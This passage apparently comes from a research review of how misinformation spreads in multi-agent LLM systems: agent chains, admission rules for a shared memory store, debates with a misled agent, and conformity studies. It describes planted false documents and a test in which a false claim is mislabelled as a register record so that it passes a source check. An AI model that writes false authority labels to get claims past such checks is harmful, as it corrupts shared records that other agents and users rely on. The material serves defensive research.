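| What happened to the claim | Share |
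|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false, unchanged | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True, but damaged or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Deleting claims can lower the share that are false but also reduce how many reference facts the answer covers. Suppose an answer contains eight of ten reference facts and four false claims. The next agent removes three false claims and one true one. The share of false claims falls from 33 to 12.5 per cent, but the answer now covers only seven of the ten facts. Jamshidi and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between removing errors and keeping information.

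### The same models in the same places

The score may have improved partly because LLaMA-3-70B writes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, whether or not it reads another agent's answer. GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. The published average score for all first agents is 0.417564, exactly the average for GPT-5.3, and the average for the last agents in three-agent chains is 0.272413, exactly the average for LLaMA. DeepSeek-V3 also gave 500 answers, one for each chain.

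The comparison with a single agent doesn't rule this out. The single agent's score of 0.417 matches GPT-5.3's average, and there is no result for LLaMA working alone. If LLaMA scored 0.27 by itself, the other two agents would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

A further test put the three models in all six possible orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. That is 0.08 to 0.09 lower than its average in first place, or a little more than half of the original improvement, so reading earlier answers does seem to have helped. GPT-5.3's accuracy barely changed, at 0.789 or 0.791 in last place and 0.792 in first, so most of the drop in accuracy probably came from ending the chain with LLaMA, not from repeated editing.

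Some of the remaining improvement may not be real if errors become harder to recognise as agents rewrite them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. The errors started as raw numbers, then passed into calculations, prose and finally approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0 per cent of them at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last. Using the same checking tools at every handover instead of only at the end cut the error survival rate from 58.4 to 16.2 per cent. If the judge in the 500 chains had a similar weakness, it would have scored later answers too highly.

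### How both findings can hold

Xie and colleagues followed one false claim and counted the agents that adopted it, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in each answer. If a first answer contains ten false claims and later agents remove nine, the average improves greatly, even if every agent adopts the tenth.

The agents also differed in what they could know for themselves. A language model learns a great deal about photosynthesis in training, so it can recognise another model's mistake on the subject without looking anything up. Its knowledge is only partly independent evidence, but it comes from outside the shared record. No model could have learned in training where a particular project keeps its data, so the agents that read the outdated notice had nothing to compare it with unless they checked the source.

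This would explain why outside evidence led to higher accuracy than a longer chain. In the same study by Jamshidi and colleagues, an agent that answered from retrieved documents had an accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the three-agent chain and 0.792 for the single agent. Its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse than the chain's, though the chain had the advantage of ending with LLaMA.

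Loops may also amplify errors. In Jamshidi's six-agent experiment, where agents read each other's answers over five rounds, the hallucination measure grew by a factor of 1.34 without any defence, and by 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. In the three-agent chains, it fell, with a corresponding factor of 0.64. The two studies score hallucinations differently, so only the direction of change is comparable. Each agent in a short chain has one chance to repeat or correct an error, while an agent in a network can read its own error repeated by another agent and take it as confirmation.

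Neither experiment isolates the effect of communication. For the outdated notice, doing so would require an exposure-matched baseline, in which agents all see the same false information but do not communicate. If four separate agents each received the notice and all four believed it, a team's 100 per cent result would be little evidence of contagion. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes a related comparison and reports that teams made about 10 to 30 per cent more errors than a single agent. Teams with a verification step contained errors better than teams whose agents worked without communicating, which suggests that communication can help when it includes a check.

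## Six agents and one memory store: which false claims get in

The outdated notice spread through teams whose agents passed their work directly to one another, though a program that screened messages stopped most planted claims. A shared memory store has a natural place for such a check, because a claim must enter the store before other agents can retrieve it. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, compares rules for which claims to let in. In its live test, six agents work for six rounds on one store, and a log records every claim they write or retrieve. A separate reader then answers a question using only the store, so the researchers can trace a false claim from its source to an answer.

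The test used three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model played all six agents and the reader in 100 configurations. A configuration sets which agent receives which document in which round. All the documents are fictional, so the researchers could decide in advance which claims were true and which documents were copies, and no model could have learned the answers in training.

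### From a web page to an answer

In one configuration, two agents receive conflicting web pages in round 2. One page reports that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its new head, and the other names Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives a document from an official register that correctly names Kyle.

In every round, each agent reads its own documents and the claims already in the store, then proposes new one-sentence claims. For each claim, it must list the documents and any stored claims it relied on. An admission rule then determines whether the claim enters the store.

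Suppose the second agent proposes that the board appointed Maro Dain, and the rule admits the claim to the store. From round 3 the other agents can retrieve that sentence without having seen the web page it came from. A correct claim from the register document can enter the store in round 4, but it cannot remove the wrong one. The store allows corrections, but none of the rules makes any, so all 1,695 false claims that entered the store stayed there. After round 6 the reader receives the stored claims and a question about the appointment. It must answer in at most ten words, or reply "unknown" if the store does not contain the answer.

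The five main rules would treat the two names differently:

| Rule | What a claim needs | Likely result for Croften |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | Nothing | Both names enter in round 2 |
| Majority vote | One cited source in support and no visible contradiction | Both names enter; the stored claim about Dain may then block the register's confirmation |
| Model judge | Approval from a language model that sees the claim, its sources and the store | Depends on the model |
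| Independence vote | Two supporting sources after near-duplicates are merged | Neither name enters, because each claim cites one source |
| Source gate | A current, authoritative source and no contradiction | Only Kyle enters, in round 4 |

The majority vote counts only the sources that a claim cites, not the agents' opinions. The judge is the same model as the agents. Sixty of the 100 configurations are base cases like this one, with the evidence spread over several agents or rounds. The other 40 give one agent two documents at once to test how the rules handle copies.

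### The cost of refusing claims

The table gives the percentage of false claims admitted, followed by the percentage of true claims admitted. Both are needed to judge a rule, because a rule that refuses everything admits no false claims.

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
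| Model judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Independence vote | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Source gate | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

The source gate was the only method that admitted true claims at a higher rate than false ones, and it failed to do so with Llama. The model judge either admitted nearly everything or refused true and false claims about equally. The majority vote did the same with Qwen and Llama, but with Gemma and Claude it refused a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. As a judge, Claude was stricter than Qwen but hardly better at telling true claims from false ones. Under the independence vote, a false claim was more than twice as likely to be admitted as a true one.

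That last result comes largely from how the researchers built the test. The independence vote admitted nothing in the 60 base configurations, probably because the agents usually cited only their own documents. If two agents each had independent evidence for a claim, the rule was never applied to both documents together. Every false claim the vote admitted came from the 20 configurations with a reworded copy, and every true one came from the 10 in which one agent received two independent sources. The source gate's false admissions all came from 10 configurations in which a false document had an authoritative label. Its false admission rate would have been zero without those 10 and higher with more of them.

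Admission rates also don't account for repetition. Llama's agents restated the same false claims many times, and the majority vote rejected 539 of the 604 they proposed. But the reader still faced a store containing a false claim 98 per cent as often as when the rule admitted everything, because one admitted copy is enough to expose the reader to the claim.

The reader's answers show that the same is true of correct claims. The next table gives the percentage of all configurations in which the reader gave the false answer, then the percentage in which it gave the true answer, counting only configurations where a true answer was available.

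| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 45 / 65 | 32 / 77 | 47 / 68 | 44 / 73 |
| Majority vote | 45 / 65 | 34 / 62 | 45 / 77 | 41 / 62 |
| Model judge | 45 / 65 | 33 / 68 | 22 / 78 | 19 / 40 |
| Independence vote | 18 / 17 | 11 / 17 | 14 / 17 | 14 / 17 |
| Source gate | 9 / 63 | 6 / 58 | 7 / 65 | 6 / 60 |

With Qwen, the source gate rejected more than half of the true claims but lowered the reader's accuracy by only two percentage points. Accuracy fell by 19 points with Gemma and 13 with Claude. Almost all of the loss was on questions that no official document could settle. The gate admitted nothing in that group of base cases, and the reader was never right. In the other two groups, the reader was right 90 per cent of the time. A team that works mostly from emails, web pages and its own measurements could end up with an almost empty store.

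Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published memory systems. Mem0 merges duplicate claims as it writes them to the store. It merged 67 per cent of the claims admitted from Gemma's agents and 86 per cent of those from Llama's, but the reader still gave the false answer about as often as before, because merging ten copies of a false claim still leaves one in the store. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and the store. With Claude's agents, this check held back about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones, because each false claim agreed with the document it came from.

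### What the reader does with a false claim

When the store contained one false claim and no true one on the same question, the reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of 553 probes, depending on the model. The reader had no reasonable way to do better. Its instructions described the store as a memory of "vetted beliefs" and told it to use nothing else, and the questions were about invented places and people, so it had no knowledge of its own to check the claim against. It also followed its instructions when a rule had admitted nothing, replying "unknown" in all 1,551 such probes.

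The result therefore shows what happens when the admission rule is the only check. It does not measure how often an agent would believe a false note if it could search the web or open the original document.

A true claim in the store made a large difference. With one false claim and at least one true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of 160 probes and gave both answers in another 46. Counting the replies that gave both, the false answer appeared in 60 per cent of Qwen's replies, 43 per cent of Gemma's, 33 per cent of Llama's and 16 per cent of Claude's. A reply that names both Kyle and Dain is still useful, because the user can see that there is a conflict to resolve.

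The protection weakened when false claims accumulated. With three or more false claims beside a true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42 per cent of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. The true claim also had an advantage, because all these tests came from scenarios like Croften, where a later document uses words such as "local records confirm". A true claim from an ordinary web page might have protected the reader less.

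### Rewording and labels

The independence vote merges near-duplicates only when it detects them. It rejected every word-for-word copy, but when a false claim arrived with a reworded copy, it admitted the claim in 72 per cent of configurations. The two documents had the same origin, but their wording differed enough for the rule to count them as separate sources.

Detectors that compare wording can miss reworded copies. This weakness matters more among agents than among people who forward the same document, because language models routinely reword text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured it with 200 news articles, using a detector that broke each article into overlapping runs of five words and compared the runs. The detector linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the versions that three language models had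 rewritten. For example, "Maro Dain now leads the Croften county board" shares no five-word run with "the Croften county board appointed Maro Dain as its new head".

Rewording had no effect on the source gate, because the gate ignored web text however many copies there were. But when the researchers labelled the reworded copy as a register document, the reader's false answers under this rule rose from zero to 70 per cent. The gate relies on the label without checking that it is accurate. The researchers supplied the label in this test, but if agents in a real team can write their own labels, a note such as Failure-First's "verified against DB" could have the same effect.

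### Lineage is not truth

Li and colleagues then gave the independence vote perfect knowledge of which document came from which, though no real system has this. They also tried a version that merges two documents if a language program judges that each implies the other. The table shows how often each rule admitted the claim, first when it was false and then when it was true.

| Rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Independent source |
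|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 / 90 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 97 |
| Model judge | 55 / 50 | 57 / 55 | 80 / 93 |
| Independence vote | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Source gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |
| Merging by meaning | 0 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 95 / 95 |
| Perfect lineage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |

Each model contributed only ten configurations to a cell, and some cells cover two models instead of four, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Perfect lineage solved the problem of rewording, and merging by meaning solved most of it. But perfect lineage admitted 95 per cent of false claims that had a second, independent source, and 90 per cent of true ones.

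No rule of this kind could have done better, because two independent sources can both be wrong. Their agreement only makes a claim more likely, as in the earlier example where three separate findings gave odds of 27 to 1. The table also understates how useful lineage is, because the researchers deliberately created cases in which independent sources agreed on a falsehood. If each source is right 70 per cent of the time, as in the cascade example, a claim on which two independent sources agree is true about 84 per cent of the time.

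Perfect lineage also has a drawback, which appears in the columns for copies. The rule excluded true claims with copied support just as it excluded false ones, so a claim from a single good source, copied once, never entered the store.

Counting each source only once can also throw away real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models six reports from two sources and asked for the probability that a statement was true. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, and calculated how many independent reports three agreeing ones were worth:

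| Correlation | Three agreeing reports from one source are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost perfectly without advice when the errors were unrelated. When the prompt told them to count each source once, they did so in all 744 such cases, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, less accurate when errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were exact copies. Restatements by agents that partly check what they repeat fall between these two cases, so a store that treats them all as copies will give some of them too little weight.

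### When the agents stop reading the store

A shared store differs most clearly from a pile of documents in the danger of write-back, where agents save their own conclusions to the store. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Memory Majority* of a loop in which a team mistakes related entries for a majority and then stores its conclusion as new evidence.

Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the 60 base configurations with the rule that admits everything, but preventing the agents from reading the store. The agents still wrote to it, and the reader still answered from it. They ran this test only with Qwen and Claude.

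| | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, agents do not | Claude, agents read the store | Claude, agents do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| False claims proposed per configuration | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claims that named a stored claim as their basis | 0 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| False claims written, total | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Configurations with a false claim in the store | 55% | 55% | 42% | 45% |
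| Reader gave the false answer | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

Almost three quarters of what Claude's agents wrote depended on reading the store, but when they could no longer read it, they wrote only one fewer false claim. The documents had supplied nearly all the falsehoods, and reading one another's claims did not lead the agents to invent many more. When the agents could not read the store, the reader gave the false answer in only two or three fewer configurations out of 60.

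Li and colleagues conclude that the loop added agreement to falsehoods that were already there. Judging by the figures, this agreement seems to have been mostly indirect. With the loop intact, Claude's agents proposed about 500 claims, of which 28 asserted the false answer and 119 the true one. The remaining 350 or so asserted neither, and included hedges and comments on existing entries. If the agents had often restated false claims outright, the count of false writes would have risen, because the rule admitted everything. A system would have recorded growing support for a false claim if it counted every reference to the claim, but almost none if it counted only plain assertions.

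The test doesn't show that write-back is harmless, partly because it left out Llama. In the same 60 configurations, with the same rule, Llama's agents wrote 307 false claims, about eleven times as many as Claude's, so much of the restating that the loop might cause would show up among them.

The choice of rule also limited the harm the loop could do. If a store admits a false claim the first time an agent proposes it, repeating the claim cannot make it any more available. Llama made 307 false writes and Qwen made 33, yet these exposed the reader almost equally often, 145 and 147 times. Repetition could matter much more under a rule that admits a claim only once it has enough support.

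A second experiment has a similar result and weakness. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent promote an invented claim to five others, all built on Qwen3-8B. The agents could search a shared collection of articles. When the five published an article each time they accepted the claim, 84.4 per cent of them believed it by the end, averaged over 540 claims. When they published nothing, 83.1 per cent did. But the promoter kept publishing in both cases, so a search could find a false article even when the five published nothing. In a related test, the model accepted the claim 88 per cent of the time when just one of ten search results was a false article.

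### Would more agreement sway a rule that counts it?

Li and colleagues did not repeat the write-back test with any of the stricter rules, so the effect of added agreement on a rule that counts support is unknown. Repeating it with their majority vote would not fully settle the question, since that rule needs only one supporting source. A better test would use a rule that accepts a claim only after several agents agree.

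Indirect evidence comes from Metales and colleagues, who asked language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw either one news report or several identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after seeing one report and 71 per cent after seeing three. The rate for Microsoft's phi4 rose from 21 to 90 per cent. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64 to 76 per cent, was small enough to be chance. With ten reports, the rates for the two smaller models fell back to 44 and 50 per cent.

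The names on the reports mattered too. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to wording, and accepted every claim when the three reports said the same thing in different words. Agents that restate a stored claim under their own names and in their own words vary both the source and the wording. A model judge could easily mistake them for independent sources, and write-back might then let in more false claims without the existing test being able to detect the increase.

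Telling the judge where the reports came from helped some models more than others. When a note explained that all three were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but the two small models hardly changed their answers. A table listing each report's outlet and original source cut Llama 3.2's acceptance from 71 to 42 per cent, while phi4 still accepted 88 per cent. Removing the copies before the judge saw them worked better for the small models. In a test on real news articles with false claims inserted, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of these claims it accepted from about 60 to 9 per cent.

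### Invented scenarios and real notes

The benchmark can show that a rule fails in a particular situation, but not how common that situation is. Li and colleagues wrote every scenario themselves and chose how many false documents would have copies or official labels. They report the live results without statistical tests. Claude Opus 5 decided which proposed claims counted as false. It agreed with each of two people on about 87 per cent of 120 sample claims, and it was more likely to miss a false claim than to call a claim false when it wasn't.

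Qi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 120 candidate notes from real agent work, which people had labelled. A rule that checked sources and scope stored almost all the good notes, but 37 per cent of what it stored should have been rejected. Their own rule, which estimated how the evidence was connected, cut that share to 3 per cent but stored fewer than half of the good notes without human help.

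A much simpler rule did better. It sent every note with connected evidence to a human reviewer and judged only the others automatically. About 3 per cent of the notes it stored were bad, and it stored 88 per cent of the good ones, although people had to review half of all the candidates. In Li and colleagues' live test, however, the same rule admitted at most 13 per cent of true claims, probably because most claims there cited a single document, whereas many of the real notes had independent support that the rule could detect.

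Real notes also fail for reasons that the Croften example leaves out. Qi and colleagues had people review 133 notes from coding agents' public records, chosen because storing them could have a large effect. The reviewers found none safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic check for verified evidence, but these were things like standard messages from testing software, file listings, and debugging details of no use in another task.

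## Debate with a misinformed member: does discussion correct or only dilute?

Unlike the agents in the memory-store test, agents in a debate can question one another about a claim. Proponents of debate usually argue that this discussion exposes mistakes. Yilun Du and colleagues made an influential early case for this in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024). In their method, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds.

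In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested how false information affects debate. In most of their debates, three honest agents discussed a question after none, one, two or all three had read the same false passage. With one misled agent, the debate did no better than a vote among three agents without discussion, and sometimes did worse. With two or three misled agents, it usually did better than the vote.

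### How the debates worked

The questions came from three existing collections. WinoGrande tests common sense with a choice of two options to fill a blank, ETHICS has questions about whether most people would call an action ethical, and Complex Web Questions (CWQ) has questions about facts that take several steps to find. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and all the agents in a debate ran on the same model.

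Llama wrote a false passage for each question. For example, one question asks which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage describes close ties between Vietnam and the country with the code 856, which is Laos.

When a single agent read a relevant false passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages and filler text usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, so most of the harm came from the false content, not the extra text. Rewriting the passage as a rumour, a hoax or a conspiracy theory made little difference.

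For the debates, the researchers kept only passages that two language models had judged misleading. On ETHICS, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for all passages, so an ordinary mistaken note would probably do less harm than these debates suggest.

The agents spoke in the same order in every round. After the first speaker proposed a solution, each agent either agreed with the current draft or explained its objection and offered a better one. The researchers settled the answer by vote or by consensus. In the voting setup, the agents cast anonymous votes after the third round and continued if they tied, up to a fifth round. In the consensus setup, the last speaker's final answer became the group's answer.

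### Three agents that never talk

On ETHICS, a misled GPT-OSS agent answering alone, with the debate's task instructions, was right 32 per cent of the time. A debate between one misled agent and two uninformed ones was right 73 per cent of the time. This improvement does not show that discussion corrected the misled agent, because the two uninformed agents could have outvoted it without discussing anything.

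To measure this effect, Becker and colleagues used an exposure-matched baseline. They took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, showing it the passage for as many answers as there were debaters who saw it. With one misled answer, the vote was right 85 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the debate.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. An uninformed answer from this model was right 86.3 per cent of the time and a misled one 32.1 per cent. If their errors were independent, a majority would be right with probability

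0.863² + 2 × 0.863 × 0.137 × 0.321 ≈ 0.82

The first term covers cases where both uninformed agents are right. The second covers cases where only one of them is right and the misled agent happens to give the same answer. The measured figure is a little higher, probably because copies of one model tend to get the same questions right. The false passage has little effect on the vote because the other two answers dilute it.

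The advantage reverses when the misled agents are in the majority. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-OSS on ETHICS.

| Misled agents | Debate, voting | Debate, consensus | Silent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 |
| 1 of 3 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 84.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 38.6 |
| 3 of 3 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

With one misled agent, debate was not significantly better than the silent vote for any model or task. On ETHICS, it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting for all three models. With a misled majority, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points under voting and up to 29 under consensus. An exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate stayed 5 to 7 points below the silent vote even when most or all of the agents were misled.

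Even with these gains, when all three agents had read the passage, their debate was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it. When none of the three had read it, debate made almost no difference to accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from hearing other agents' views. In a fully misled group, no agent has an untainted view to share, yet the debate still beat the silent vote in most cases. Each debater considered the question several times, while each agent in the silent vote answered only once. Adding more votes did not close the gap, since a vote among 15 misled answers from GPT-OSS on ETHICS was right only 31.6 per cent of the time. A fairer test would compare the debate with one misled agent that reconsidered its own answer for three rounds.

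The prompts also differed. The debate prompt included the passage in a participant's description, while the silent-vote prompt presented it alongside the task. If agents were more likely to ignore the passage in a participant's description, some of the apparent benefit of debate came from the prompt's wording.

### Many disagreements, little persuasion

A false answer could spread because the misled agent argues well or because it disagrees often. To separate these causes, Becker and colleagues counted how often an uninformed agent adopted another agent's answer after disagreeing with it.

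In the GPT-OSS debates on ETHICS where the misled agent began with the false answer, an uninformed agent disagreed with it 76 per cent of the time and adopted its answer after 20 per cent of those disagreements. It disagreed with its uninformed colleague only 7 per cent of the time, but adopted that colleague's answer after half of those disagreements. The chance of a switch from the first round to the second was therefore

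- towards the misled agent: 0.76 × 0.20 ≈ 0.15
- towards the uninformed colleague: 0.07 × 0.50 ≈ 0.04

The misled agent was less persuasive in each disagreement but had about ten times as many disagreements. Because it had two uninformed colleagues to sway, the average came to 0.30 switches per debate. Misled agents were less persuasive for every model and task, although the difference could be due to chance in two of the nine combinations. Part of the reason is that an uninformed agent that disagrees with another usually has the right answer.

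Discussion did correct some misled agents. On ETHICS, the share of them holding the false answer fell from 53–64 per cent in the first round to 31–47 per cent in the third. Over the same rounds, the share of uninformed agents holding it rose from 16 per cent to 26–31 per cent. Using the middle of each range, the average number of agents per debate with the false answer went from

0.585 + 2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

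to

0.39 + 2 × 0.285 ≈ 1.0

The same calculation gives about 0.5 in both rounds on CWQ and 0.8 in both on WinoGrande. Discussion moved the error between agents but hardly reduced it. This is a problem when three agents decide by majority vote, because a false answer held by one agent wins if a second adopts it.

Correct information did have some advantage over misinformation on WinoGrande. Giving one agent a passage that supported the right answer produced 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit of giving it to all three. Misleading one agent did only 25 to 28 per cent of the harm of misleading all three. The difference was smaller on CWQ, and absent there for GLM.

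A misled agent had the most influence when it spoke last. Its colleagues then adopted its answer after 24 to 62 per cent of disagreements, compared with 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted disagreements at the end of each round. A colleague that still disagrees at that point has already seen and rejected the misled agent's answer if that agent spoke first, but has not yet had a chance to respond if it spoke last.

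The last speaker had even more influence under consensus, because their answer became the group's. With one misled agent, voting scored 7 to 13 points higher than consensus on ETHICS.

Larger groups did not correct many misled agents either. In debates among five agents on WinoGrande, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Llama agents recovered more often when they debated with more uninformed agents, from 15 per cent with two to 36 per cent with four, but GPT-OSS agents did not. Accuracy fell from 75–87 per cent with no misled agents to 37–58 per cent when all five were misled.

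### A verifier and a one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues added a verifier to debates with one misled agent. The verifier read the discussion before the vote, listed claims that the task did not support, and judged from its own knowledge whether they were plausible. Its report changed 2 to 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. The researchers attribute this to timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier also had no source to consult, so it could call a claim doubtful but not establish that it was false.

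It worked better to warn every agent in its instructions that any extra information might be wrong, and to tell it to "verify it against your own knowledge and the task itself". When all three agents were misled, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine model-task combinations, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. With one misled agent, it raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande, and on ETHICS for GPT-OSS, but did little where the uninformed majority was already winning the vote.

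The warning could also make agents ignore good information. When the passage was true or there was no passage, adding the warning changed accuracy under voting by −6 to +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But each comparison used only 98 to 148 questions and a single run, so a real loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Averaging over all questions also makes any harm from the warning hard to see. A true passage can correct a group only on questions the group would otherwise get wrong, and on ETHICS the uninformed debates already reached the right answer about 89 per cent of the time. If the warning made agents reject 15 per cent of useful corrections there, overall accuracy would fall by less than 2 points.

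### Does resistance also block correction?

Two other studies separated the questions a model first answered correctly from those it first answered wrongly. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four small open models. Each model answered alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of six invented colleagues, who gave no reasons.

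| Colleagues' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |
| All correct | – | 51.5% |

When a model's peers were unanimously wrong, the rate of harmful changes to its answers rose by 47 points, but when they were unanimously correct, the rate of helpful changes rose by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, though they point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

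The choice of comparison group also exaggerates the gap. In the split group, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, which left less room for a unanimous correct group to help. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous colleagues almost every time, giving up 95.5 per cent of its right answers when they were all wrong and correcting 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones when they were all right. Yet comparing these rates with those from the split group makes the model look about twice as easy to mislead as to correct.

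Models that were already wrong also switched to their colleagues' unanimous wrong answer in 56.8 per cent of cases. This helps to create a false consensus, because agents that would have made different mistakes now make the same one.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests whether instructions can help a model resist bad influence while staying open to good influence. The paper defines resistance as the share of right answers a model keeps when its colleagues unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrects when they unanimously give the right one. The table shows some of the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, averaged over 23 open models.

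| Added instruction | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Be a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Change your answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Work through the question step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Asking a model to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how reliable the colleagues are. The break-even point is

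15.3 / 7.9 ≈ 1.9

so the instruction pays only if an agent that is right meets wrong colleagues about twice as often as an agent that is wrong meets right ones. Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. A request to reflect cut harmful changes under unanimous wrong colleagues from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent, but also cut helpful changes under unanimous correct ones from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent.

The instructions that asked for an immediate answer all showed roughly the same trade-off, in which the more an instruction made agents resist mistaken colleagues, the less receptive it made them to correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the instruction about specific reasons in order to avoid this trade-off, but it failed too. A mistaken colleague can write the same kind of message as a correct one, so an instruction to trust colleagues less applies to both.

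Step-by-step reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer for itself, but did little for either on subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects this way after noticing the pattern, which weakens the division as a test, although a rater who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that these models usually get wrong, reasoning produced the ordinary trade-off between resistance and receptivity.

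In the study by Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Their models were smaller, and the models reasoned before seeing the other agents' answers and could still see that reasoning when they answered again. A model that had argued for a wrong answer could therefore rely on its own argument, which is a form of self-propagation. Hussain and Nielbo asked the question again without showing the model its earlier answer.

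### When the author cannot be questioned

Every agent that opens a shared file reads a false note in it, while a misled debater's passage reaches only one agent at first. A shared file is therefore most like the debates in which all three agents read the passage, and least like those with one misled agent. A vote among agents that have all read the note gives little protection, because there are no unexposed agents to dilute the error. A team could keep that protection by having some agents answer before they open the file, as in the cascade model.

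In a debate, the misled agent can also change its mind, which offset the spread of its error to colleagues. The author of an old note may have finished its session, and the note will not change unless somebody edits it. Later readers can still adopt the claim, so the error can keep spreading without its author being corrected. If the file shows only its current text, the most recent writer may also have some of the last speaker's advantage, though none of these experiments tested that.

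The scripted colleagues in the other two studies resemble a written note more than a live debater, because they make a claim and cannot answer questions about it. The results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, may be the best guide to how models treat notes about a project's private details, because a model can neither work out such facts nor be sure of remembering them. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance of only 17.8 per cent and receptivity of 94.3 per cent on SimpleQA. The models accepted nearly everything, much as the reader in the memory-store test did.

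Scripted colleagues were less persuasive when they declared themselves absolutely certain than when they simply stated an answer. On MMLU, they overturned 18.6 per cent of right answers when they claimed certainty and 22.8 per cent with a plain statement. Adding a vague one-line reason raised the figure slightly, to 24.9 per cent. A vague reason in a shared file might therefore do more harm than a claim of certainty, although the effect of adding a reason varied between models.

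The warning about unreliable information is easy to apply to shared documents because it needs no reply from the author. But agents following it check claims against their own knowledge, which doesn't help with a project's private details. Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking up a claim or checking it with a tool would improve resistance and receptivity at once, even where reasoning cannot, but they have not tested this.

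## When the facts are split among agents: contradictions lost in reporting

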